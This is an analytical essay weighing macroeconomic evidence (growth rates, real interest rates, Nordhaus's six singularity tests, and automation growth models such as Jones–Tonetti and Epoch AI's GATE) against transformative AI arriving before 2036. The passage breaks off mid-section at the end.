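# Macroeconomic evidence against transformative AI before 2036

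## The claim and what evidence for it must do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of its arrival are based on how fast AI systems improve, what they cost to train, or what researchers in the field expect. A smaller literature uses economic data instead. The reasoning is that if a change on that scale were less than ten years away, it should already show up in economic growth, asset prices or worker productivity. Several economists looked for such signs and did not find them. In its strong form, the conclusion is that economic data leave less than a one in ten chance of transformative AI before 2036.

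The date and the 10 percent threshold both come from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) specified that the twenty years end in 2036. The two numbers became prominent in 2021, when Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* drew on the organisation's technical reports to estimate a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036. Less than half of the twenty years now remains. If the yearly chance were constant and added up to 10 percent over twenty years, only about 5 percent would be left for the last ten, so anyone who thought the chance constant could accept the sceptical claim without any economic data. Karnofsky did not think it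 constant, since his estimate was still above 10 percent in 2021, when a quarter of the period had passed.

Sceptics have drawn on data about economic growth, asset prices and productivity. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) notes that world output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked in growth and related statistics for signs of an "economic singularity", a point after which growth keeps accelerating, and concluded that it is not near. In 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would have driven up real interest rates (interest rates after expected inflation), and that low rates meant markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years. Halperin was still discussing the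 absence of Silicon Valley's growth expectations from interest rates in March 2026, on Macro Musings' *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). According to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, many economists point out that productivity growth has been sluggish for a long time, which is not what one would expect just before a take-off.

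These verdicts fall well short of establishing "less than ten percent", and the sceptics mostly did not draw that conclusion. Nordhaus's "not near" is not a probability. In a forum discussion of his paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader guessed that Nordhaus would put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at no more than about 10 percent. Another, who accepted the tests as evidence, said only that such arguments alone would probably put his own estimate below 50 percent. Chow and his co-authors write that nobody can derive exact numbers for the market's implicit forecast. The ten percent figure therefore has to be calculated, which requires a definition of the event and some idea of how strong the evidence is.

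### Capability and economic effect

One way to define transformative AI is by what it can do. Karnofsky's detailed 2016 definition includes AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that then accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. It also includes AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to transform the world, and AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives a transition of the same size. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky later narrowed the definition to systems that can automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology.

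The other way to define transformative AI is by its effect on the economy. Davidson's threshold is explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the modern rate of roughly 3 percent. At 30 percent, the world economy would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. According to the long version of Davidson's study from Open Philanthropy, a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of his, defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Finance economists have used looser definitions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines it as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of human extinction.

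Karnofsky expected AI that met his capability test to have the historic effect as well, but he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, and economists have since given reasons to treat them separately. Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), modelled AI that can automate most human labour. Growth in his model rises from 2 to 11 percent, an extraordinary rate but still far below 30 percent. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also separated capability from economic effect, over a shorter period. They expected AI systems far more capable than today's by 2030, but output, productivity and employment close to their historical trends. They gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, meaning systems that begin to carry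 out days of skilled work on their own, but their median forecast of US growth through 2030 was 2.5 percent a year, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the respondents cited slow diffusion, since electrification and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics.

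Macroeconomic data are direct evidence only of AI's economic effect. National accounts record what an economy produced, so a system able to do most jobs adds nothing to measured output, apart from the cost of building it, until firms use it. To infer from ordinary growth figures that capable systems are unlikely, one therefore needs a further premise about how long such systems take to affect growth.

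Suppose that in 2035 a laboratory finishes a system that meets Karnofsky's test. Firms then have to buy it, find the computing power to run it, and reorganise their work around it, so growth doesn't take off until 2039. Transformative AI would have arrived before the deadline under the capability definition but not under the growth definition. Earlier, weaker systems may have raised growth a little, but the growth and productivity figures of 2026 could look the same as if no such system ever appeared. Muehlhauser allowed for this case in a footnote. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within the period, only a decent chance that it would be more or less "locked in" by then. He compared this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen.

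The definition of transformative AI can change the conclusion even when the forecaster's views about AI stay the same. A forecaster might give capable systems a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and think that half of those cases would bring explosive growth by the same date. The probability of transformative AI is then 20 percent if the term means capable systems, but 10 percent if it means explosive growth.

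Unlike the statistics, asset prices reflect what investors expect to happen. A thirty-year bond bought in 2026 matures in 2056. Chow and his co-authors argue that its yield depends on whether investors expect consumption to be high at some point before it matures, so an investor who foresaw capable systems in 2035 and a boom in the 2040s should already want a higher return. If low long-term rates count against transformative AI at all, they also count against this case, where the economy responds late. But a high thirty-year rate would not show whether investors had 2035 or 2045 in mind.

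### How strong the evidence must be

The effect of evidence on a probability is easiest to work out in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence changes the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

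odds after = odds before × P(evidence | transformative AI by 2036) ÷ P(evidence | no transformative AI by 2036)

Evidence that lowers the odds of transformative AI by 2036 from 1 to 4 (20 percent) to 1 to 9 (10 percent) must be 9/4, or 2.25, times as likely in a world without it as in a world with it. If the starting probability is 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7, the required factor is 27/7, or about 3.9.

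There are reasons for both starting points. Karnofsky's 2021 summary of forecasting methods includes a survey of AI researchers that implied about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Chow and his co-authors used yearly chances smoothed from a 2022 forecast by Cotra, 2 percent until 2030 and 3 percent through 2036, which combine to give about 21 percent for the years 2027 to 2035. AI has advanced a good deal since both forecasts, so a forecaster in 2026 could easily start at 30 percent or higher. Other people would think transformative AI by 2036 unlikely even without the economic data. One method in Karnofsky's summary, which uses only the number of years, researchers and computations that have gone into AI so far without success, gave a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036.

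Ratios of 2.25 or 3.9 may be hard to reach, even though a medical test with a ratio of 3.9 would be mediocre. The evidence is mostly that growth has not accelerated and interest rates have not jumped, and the absence of these changes is strong evidence only if they were due by now. Bare ground in October is poor evidence against snow at Christmas, because in most years with a white Christmas the ground is bare in October as well.

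The same arithmetic gives the share of cases in which a sign had to be due. The assumption most favourable to the sceptic is that a world without transformative AI by 2036 never produces a false alarm. The probability of seeing no sign yet is then 1 in that world, so the likelihood ratio depends only on how often a world heading for transformative AI by 2036 would still look ordinary in late 2026.

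| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10 percent | Share of worlds with transformative AI by 2036 that must already show a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.6 | 37 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.25 | 56 percent |
| 30 percent | 3.9 | 74 percent |
| 50 percent | 9 | 89 percent |

A sceptic who starts at 20 percent has to hold that most futures in which transformative AI arrives by 2036 would already show signs of it in the data, some nine years before the deadline. If only one such future in five would show signs by now, their absence lowers the probability only from 20 percent to about 17. False alarms are also possible, since interest rates can rise because of a war or a budget deficit, and productivity can rise in an ordinary boom. If one world in ten without transformative AI shows a misleading sign, the required share in the table rises from 56 percent to 60.

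Several weak pieces of evidence can together amount to strong evidence because likelihood ratios multiply, so two ratios of 1.5 make 2.25. But this simple multiplication is valid only if the pieces are independent given whether the claim is true, and here they overlap. Bond investors read the growth and productivity releases. If ordinary productivity figures are why investors do not expect a boom, low interest rates repeat some of the evidence already in those figures.

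### From prices to beliefs, and from beliefs to the truth

Arguments from asset prices first infer what investors expect from prices, then infer what will happen from what investors expect. Either inference can fail on its own. The economics blog Marginal Revolution combined them in one line when it summarised the case from interest rates: "if we believe the markets, it is not coming for some time" (Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025)).

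Inferring investors' beliefs from a price requires a model of how beliefs set prices. In the standard model, people who expect to be much richer save less, so real rates rise. In Maresca's model, the real rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero while growth speeds up, so a low yield could mean that investors expect a large acceleration or none at all. Andrews and Farboodi, who studied bond yields around the release dates of AI models, say that what their results imply about investors' expectations of consumption depends on the economic model used to interpret them.

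Inferring the truth from investors' beliefs requires an argument that investors are well informed. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge this, and present low interest rates as evidence that either transformative AI is far off or markets are badly wrong. They lean towards the former because a mistake that large would leave something like a trillion dollars of profit available in US government bonds alone. They also cite cases in which investors seemed to know what the public did not. In one, shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent after a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, although the government had not disclosed that the bomb used lithium.

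The lithium case is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1954 some people already knew that lithium was being used, so trading could carry their knowledge into the price. Nobody today knows when transformative AI will arrive. Investors would have to forecast it over a decade, with no precedent in the history of bond markets, and Chow and his co-authors list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons among the work still to do. They also credit the economist Eugene Fama with the point that any comparison of actual prices with "correct" ones tests the pricing model and the market's efficiency at the same time. If transformative AI arrived in 2034 after years of low rates, an observer could not tell from the rates alone whether the model or the market had been wrong.

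The likelihood ratio depends on the product of the probabilities behind the two inferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if transformative AI is coming by 2036, there is a 50 percent chance that investors expect it by now, and that if they expect it, there is a 70 percent chance that real rates are visibly higher. Then if transformative AI is coming, there is only a 35 percent chance of seeing high rates today. Even if rates were never high when transformative AI wasn't coming, low rates would be only about 1.5 times likelier without it than with it, and seeing them would lower a starting probability of 20 percent to 14 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, both chances would have to be about 75 percent. To reach 10 percent from a starting probability of 30 percent, both would have to be about 86 percent.

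## Nordhaus's growth model and his tests for a singularity

Growth statistics, like asset prices, can be evidence against a coming take-off only if a model predicts what the years before one look like. Nordhaus supplied such a model in a paper he circulated in September 2015, revised in January 2017 and published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He changed some of the tests between versions but reached the same conclusion. In the published introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls the conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warning.

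### Substitution in spending

Nordhaus starts from his estimate that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent per year between 1940 and 2014. This alone implies nothing about the growth of the whole economy, because people also need food and houses, and firms need labour, energy and materials. Cheap information speeds up growth only to the extent that it can replace these other goods and inputs.

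Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written e here. Suppose computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to everything else. If e is above 1, the quantity of computing people buy relative to everything else rises by more than 1 percent, so computing takes a larger share of their spending. If e is below 1, it rises by less than 1 percent and the share shrinks.

Nordhaus first looks at substitution by consumers. He imagines an economy that produces information and handicrafts, with fast productivity growth in information and hardly any in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, people spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts, and overall growth sinks towards the handicraft rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. If the elasticity is above 1, spending moves towards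 information and overall growth rises. But overall growth cannot exceed productivity growth in the information sector, so consumers' choices alone cannot produce a singularity.

The shift is also slow. The ratio of the two spending shares grows by (e − 1) times the gap in productivity growth, or 2.5 percent a year if e is 1.25 and the gap is 10 percentage points. Computers made up about 2 percent of American consumer spending in 2000. At that pace, their share would have reached 2.6 percent by 2010, close to the actual figure, and annual consumption growth would have risen by only 0.06 percentage points.

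To find out which case applies, Nordhaus compared price changes with changes in spending shares for up to 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Over the whole period to 2012, when a category's relative price rose by 1 percent, its share of spending rose by about 0.44 percent, implying an e of about 0.56. Between 1990 and 2013, categories whose relative prices rose lost share instead, implying an e of about 1.17, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1. He estimates that these shifts in total lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a small cost disease effect.

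### Substitution in production

Only substitution by producers can end in a singularity. In Nordhaus's model, firms make output Y from information capital K, whose quality is A, and from labour L, which stands for all other inputs as well:

Y = F(A × K, L)

Households save a constant fraction s of output, and their savings become new capital. All technical progress takes the form of a rising A, so capital keeps getting better while an hour of labour stays the same. When e is constant, F has a standard form, in which the constant a sets the weight of capital:

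Y = [a(AK)^((e−1)/e) + (1−a)L^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

The product AK is effective capital: one machine that is twice as good counts as two. Output growth is the average growth of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of income:

growth of Y = capital share × (growth of A + growth of K) + labour share × growth of L

If markets are competitive, each input earns what it adds to output, and the income shares follow from the production function:

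capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1−a) × (AK/L)^((e−1)/e)

When e is below 1, the exponent is negative, so as effective capital accumulates, its owners' share of income falls. Labour, which is not improving, gets more and more weight in the growth formula. Growth of output per person therefore falls to zero, however fast computers improve. Nordhaus's examples of work that could hold an economy back like this include laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children.

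When e is exactly 1, the shares stay constant, and growth is also constant in the long run. With a capital share of 35 percent, constant labour and progress of 10 percent a year, output would grow by about 5.4 percent a year.

When e is above 1, the exponent is positive and the capital share climbs towards 100 percent. Output then becomes roughly proportional to effective capital, and, leaving out depreciation,

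growth of Y = growth of A + s × Y/K

Output per unit of capital, Y/K, rises as fast as A. If A grows by 10 percent a year, the second term doubles about every seven years. Growth has no ceiling here because capital, unlike labour, is produced by the economy. Better machines raise output, and part of the extra output becomes more machines.

Nordhaus argues that energy and raw materials need not limit growth, because firms can in principle cut the resources they use per unit of output as fast as they expand production. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

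### The simulation

Nordhaus ran the model with constant labour, progress of 10 percent a year and an e of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, but their wages were growing by 200 percent a year in year 80. He adds that slower growth of effective capital would greatly delay the singularity.

The formula for income shares explains why it takes so long. With an e of 1.25, the exponent is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, so the ratio of capital income to labour income grows only a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, the ratio grows by 2 percent. For the capital share to rise from 35 to 50 percent, the ratio must rise from 0.54 to 1, which takes about 31 years. Reaching 80 percent, a ratio of 4, takes about 100 years. The process runs faster in the simulation because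 saving adds to the capital stock, so effective capital grows by more than 10 percent a year.

The 80 percent level matters because growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year at about that point, the rate Nordhaus uses to date the singularity. His threshold is lower than the 30 percent that defines explosive growth.

He also writes that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerates, whereas Chow and his co-authors expect them to rise. His own equation seems to imply a rise too, because it has output per unit of capital growing without limit, and the return on capital should grow with it.

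### Six tests and their results

The tests check whether the American economy resembles the early part of such a path. The 2017 revision has six tests, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the same six from the published article. The table gives the revision's results. Total factor productivity is output growth that more labour or capital does not explain.

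| Prediction | US data | Finding | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| e between capital and labour is above 1 | Non-farm business, 1948–2014, and earlier studies | 0.66 to 1.12 for the whole period, depending on method | Ambiguous; no date |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Peak in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative; no date |
| Capital share of income rises | Whole economy and non-farm business, 1948–2015 | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive; 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years |
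| Real capital rises ever faster relative to output | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Ratio fell 0.5 percent a year to 1990, 1.2 percent in the 1990s and 0.2 percent after 2000 | Negative; no date |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Information equipment up from 1.8 to 3.7 percent; software, research and other intellectual property up from 2.8 to 6.4 percent | Positive; more than 100 years away |
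| Productivity speeds up outside the information industries, which would reveal unmeasured progress | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | 7.6 percent a year in computers and electronics; no general acceleration elsewhere | Negative; no date |

The test of e is the most important, because everything else in the model depends on e, but it is also the least conclusive. Nordhaus estimates e at 1.08 for the whole period without a trend for biased technical progress, and at 0.66 when he allows progress to steadily favour one of the two inputs. It is hard to tell from the data which estimate is right, because a rising capital share has two possible explanations. Either e is above 1 and effective capital has outgrown labour, or e is below 1 and progress has improved labour faster than capital, making capital the scarce input.

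Earlier estimates of e, the elasticity of substitution, also differ. Among those Nordhaus reviews, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found about 1.25, the value he uses in his simulation, while Oberfield and Raval (2014) found 0.7 for American manufacturing. For information equipment alone, Nordhaus calculates about 1.6 over 1929 to 2015, but only 0.7 since 2000.

Even a better estimate of e in the past may not predict its future value. Nordhaus sees no reason for e to stay constant, and his example of an aircraft suggests how it could change. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none, as with a drone, makes output per pilot unlimited. Nearly all the capital in the data needed people to operate it. If capable AI does not, it could push e above 1 as soon as firms adopt it, without any earlier sign of the change in the estimates for 1948 to 2014.

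The two positive results, for the capital share and the information share, deserve more attention than the phrase "not near" suggests. Nordhaus pointed out in the 2015 draft that these two tests barely depend on price indexes, so measurement errors hardly affect them, and he thought they were perhaps the most useful. The test of real capital against output does depend on price indexes. If statisticians miss improvements in machines, measured capital can fall relative to output even in an economy on its way to a singularity, because each machine produces more than its recorded quantity implies.

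The capital share even rose at about the rate the simulation implies. From a starting share of 35 percent, the simulation's formula gives an initial increase of roughly 0.45 percentage points a year, and Nordhaus's trend since 2000 is 0.47. The match is probably a coincidence, because the model's capital is information capital, whereas he measures all income other than labour compensation, including rents, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. He also cites work that attributes a large part of the increase to housing or measurement problems, and calls for more research before anyone links it to information technology.

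His date for the information share comes from an equally simple extrapolation. Information equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. At the same growth rate, they would reach 80 percent in roughly another 140 years. But Nordhaus takes the 80 percent figure from a different quantity, the capital share of income in his simulation.

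Nordhaus tests for hidden progress to answer an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasons that if airlines received much better software than the statistics record, their output would rise without any recorded increase in inputs, and measured productivity growth in air transport would jump. He finds no broad pattern of this kind. The method works for the 77 percent of information technology that businesses buy, but not for the products that consumers buy, which amount to about 2.5 percent of GDP. He writes that even if productivity growth in those products were 10 percentage points a year higher than recorded, total productivity growth would be understated by only 0.025 percentage points a year. The correct figure is 0.25, which is 2.5 percent of 10. An understatement of that size is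 noticeable next to productivity growth of 1 percent, but far too small to hide an acceleration toward 20 percent growth.

The data are also old. The capital stocks workbook in the replication archive, *Data and Code for* (Nordhaus, 2021), was last modified in June 2014, more than six years before publication. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the paper relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks the same indicators, scores each by set rules, and cautions that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth is coming.

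The first draft had a different list of seven tests, one of consumer demand and six of production, and Nordhaus counted five as negative. He later replaced two of the production tests with the tests of e and of hidden progress, and stopped counting the demand test. In one of the dropped tests, the price of capital goods relative to wages should have fallen ever faster, but the yearly decline slowed from 1.4 percent in 1960–1990 to 0.5 percent after 2000. In the other, wage growth should have risen, but it fell from 1.8 percent a year to 1.1.

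The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Nordhaus's draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and reported that the data reject four of its six predictions. The revision also happens to have four unfavourable results out of six, but not the same four, and one of them is only ambiguous. Hanson adds that the best estimates put e below 1, but the range in Nordhaus's survey doesn't support so firm a statement.

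### What changes if AI speeds up research

Hanson also remarks in passing that growth in the model accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes", and adds that other models of a singularity are possible. The remark can be read as an objection to the assumption behind all the dates, which is that capital improves at the same rate of 10 percent a year in the seventieth year of the simulation as in the first.

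Many people who expect transformative AI soon have a different process in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* describes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, in which an AI with general human abilities could improve itself because AI research is a human activity. Technical progress would then speed up over time.

The table below uses Nordhaus's formula to show how much this matters. It keeps his e of 1.25 and changes only how fast capital improves. As before, it leaves out the extra capital that comes from higher saving.

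| Yearly improvement of capital | Years for the capital share to go from 35 to 50 percent | Years to go from 35 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent throughout | 31 | 100 |
| 30 percent throughout | 10 | 33 |
| 10 percent at first, doubling every five years | 12 | 19 |

If the rate of improvement doubles every five years, the process takes about two decades instead of a century. But the two paths are hard to tell apart in the early years. After three years, the capital share is 36.7 percent with accelerating progress and 36.4 percent without it, a gap well within the series' ordinary variation. Extrapolating past trends in the capital share, as Nordhaus does, gives a date around 2100 in both cases.

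If e is below 1 and progress improves only capital, output per person has a ceiling. Better computers from faster research would bring the economy to that ceiling sooner but would not raise it, so Nordhaus's conclusion holds despite the objection.

Research could, however, make labour more productive too. Nordhaus briefly models this possibility, assuming that new knowledge depends on the output devoted to research, raised to a power β. Output is technology times labour, so with constant labour the growth rate of technology is proportional to technology^(β−1). If β is above 1, the growth rate rises without limit as technology advances. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by about 30 percent. He notes that growth economists have not taken the explosive case seriously, because productivity growth has not accelerated and because a β above 1 means research never runs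 into diminishing returns.

But the condition that β exceed 1 depends on labour being scarce. Suppose machines do all the work in both research and production, so that output is technology times capital. Capital then grows at a rate equal to the saving rate times technology, which rises with every discovery, and the growing output funds more research. Growth accelerates without limit even if β is well below 1. If machines do only the research and production still needs a fixed number of human workers, growth slows down in the same equations when β is below 1. So the central question is still substitution, but now it is whether AI can replace people in both research and production.

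None of the six tests measures research separately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects capital, including software, to take a rising share of the costs of both research and production during a transition. A rise confined to AI laboratories would barely change the national capital share, but it could be the first sign of AI that meets Karnofsky's narrower definition, which requires only that systems can do the human work of advancing science and technology.

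The tests are therefore stronger evidence against some routes to transformative AI by 2036 than against others. On Nordhaus's route, with an e of 1.25 and steady progress, an economy would need a capital share of at least 70 percent in 2026 to reach an 80 percent share and 20 percent growth in 2036. The American share was around 40 percent in 2015 and rising by half a percentage point a year, so the data come close to ruling out that route by 2036. They are much weaker evidence against a route on which AI speeds up research first and changes production only late. Ruling out Nordhaus's route would lower a forecaster's probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 20 percent to 10 percent only if that route accounted for more than half of the original 20.

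## How early growth data would show an acceleration

If growth accelerated in the way Nordhaus describes, the data would show signs of it decades before growth became explosive. If it accelerated faster, the aggregate figures might start to change only a few years ahead. The shorter this lead time, the less the ordinary growth figures of 2026 count against an acceleration in 2035.

### A small sector that grows fast

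A sector's contribution to economic growth is its share of output times its own growth rate. Suppose a sector produces 0.5 percent of output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. In the first year the sector adds 0.5 percent × 200 percent, or 1 percentage point, to growth. In the second year it starts with about 1.5 percent of output and adds about 3 points.

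| Year | Sector's share of output at the start | Points it adds to growth | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 percent | 1.0 | 3.0 percent |
| 2 | 1.5 percent | 2.9 | 4.9 percent |
| 3 | 4.2 percent | 8.3 | 10.2 percent |
| 4 | 11.3 percent | 22.7 | 24.4 percent |
| 5 | 27.3 percent | 54.7 | 56.1 percent |

In the year before the table begins, the sector added only a third of a percentage point to growth. Growth of 3 percent in year 1 would look like an ordinary good year, even though growth would reach 24 percent three years later.

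A sector that grows more slowly gives more years of warning, because it has to become larger before it can dominate. The next table shows how many years pass between the first extra percentage point of growth and total growth of 30 percent.

| Yearly growth of the sector | Years of warning | First extra point, if growth reaches 30 percent in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10.9 | 2024 |
| 60 percent | 8.8 | 2026 |
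| 100 percent | 5.4 | 2030 |
| 200 percent | 3.2 | 2032 |

If growth reaches 30 percent in 2035, the 2026 data would include an extra percentage point of growth only if the sector grows by about 60 percent a year or less. Even then, the extra point would be hard to distinguish from a business cycle.

Both tables assume that the sector's prices keep up with other prices. In practice, a product that becomes abundant usually becomes cheap, and national accounts weight each sector by the value of what it sells. If the price fell by two thirds whenever the quantity tripled, the sector would stay at 0.5 percent of output and add at most 1 percentage point a year to growth indefinitely. Computing has behaved much like this. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a phone holds about 100 million times more transistors than a comparable device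 of the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of American value added has stayed in the low single digits since 1985. Whether AI repeats the pattern depends on e and on how much work only people can still do.

### Growth models with bottlenecks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old. In their model, output requires a range of tasks, with capital performing the automated ones and workers performing the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Households invest a constant fraction of output, so investment grows at the same rate as output and would not show an acceleration any earlier.

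Two forces act on the capital share in this model. Automating another task raises it. Accumulating more capital lowers it, as in Nordhaus's model when e is below 1. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The capital share then climbs from zero to about a third, while growth settles at a steady rate. In another, technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation goes just fast enough to hold the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout, following

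growth of output = growth of technology + automated fraction of tasks × growth of capital

Capital grows no faster than output on this path, so growth is at most 4 percent when machines do half of the tasks, 10 percent when they do 80 percent of them and 20 percent when they do 90 percent. Most of the acceleration comes near the end of the path. The two simulations also weaken Nordhaus's capital-share test, which would be positive in the economy that does not accelerate and negative in the one that does.

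Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a similar model to American data since 1950, with e at 0.5, and let automation speed up research as well as production. In the model, output is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. The 4 percent gain adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over twenty years, too little for anyone to detect. They ran three versions of the model. In the first, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the second, people always keep 3 percent of the tasks and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. The third lies in between. The three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so in this model nobody could tell from growth statistics during that time whether growth will eventually explode or stagnate.

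The slow pace depends on inputs that Jones and Tonetti call preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. In their January version, capital's productivity had grown faster than labour's by at least 5 percentage points a year; they cut that figure to 3 in March. Jones's talk adds a scenario in which the pace of progress in computer chips spreads to the whole economy, and growth climbs from 2 percent through 4.7 and 7.3 to 13 percent. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor interprets the chart as showing growth of 13 percent in 2040.

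### Models in which output feeds back into growth

If machines do all the research, the bottleneck in producing ideas disappears. Aghion and his co-authors show that output can then become infinite in finite time, a mathematical way of saying that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. In the simplest case, the growth rate of technology is proportional to technology raised to a power k, and the solution is

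growth rate = 1 ÷ (k × years left until the explosion)

With k equal to 1, growth passes 3 percent about 33 years before the explosion and 30 percent about 3 years before it, which gives three decades of warning. An economy on this curve that was due to reach 30 percent in 2035 would have grown by about 8 percent in 2026, so the data rule out this path. Growth could look ordinary in 2026 and still reach 30 percent in 2035 if k were about 3, but then each doubling of technology would multiply the growth rate by eight.

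Growth data would give a long warning of explosive growth only if growth were already accelerating. Davidson's 2021 study, published by Coefficient Giving as *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, explains why it probably is not. For about 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and more technology, which in turn made output grow faster. In the late nineteenth century the demographic transition broke the link from output to population, and growth in the leading economies became steady. AI could restore the link, because firms can use output to build more machines that do the work of people. Davidson's argument implies that explosive growth is possible by 2100, but that growth would start to accelerate only once AI replaced labour on a large scale. The theory therefore predicts steady growth until then, whether or not that point is near.

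*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from the research group Epoch AI, combines this feedback with a model of how companies build AI. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, more computing power lets AI perform more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Tasks are complements, with a default e of about 0.6. A planner who foresees these effects chooses how much to invest. The model limits how fast the stock of chips can grow, but leaves out robots and technical progress unrelated to AI.

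*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of its model, reports that with the default settings the planner immediately invests about 20 percent of world output in AI, long before the systems earn much. Growth then runs at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent for roughly a decade of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although 30 percent growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Growth is still 12 percent at 40 percent automation after adding three frictions: investors are uncertain, developers capture little of the value they create, and displaced workers find no other tasks.

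GATE's default path has growth of 23 percent in 2027. That figure astonished the hosts of a podcast review, Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Potlogea and Ho also call it extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why the model calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, when the $500 billion Stargate project was considered enormous. Adding investor uncertainty and value that investors can't capture reduces the initial investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. If investors had the foresight and returns that GATE assumes, the effects would be unmistakable by now. Their absence mainly counts against those two assumptions, because investors who doubted the returns would have spent far less even if the technology were on schedule.

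The model also has a parameter for how much more computing power it takes to automate nearly all tasks than to automate the first ones, and this gap largely determines the length of the warning. If the gap is small, AI takes over a large part of the economy soon after crossing a threshold, but if it is large, automation can take many decades. Growth data from before the threshold are of little use for estimating the gap.

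### Long warning or short warning

Those who expect a long warning point first to bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs:

output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(e/(1−e))

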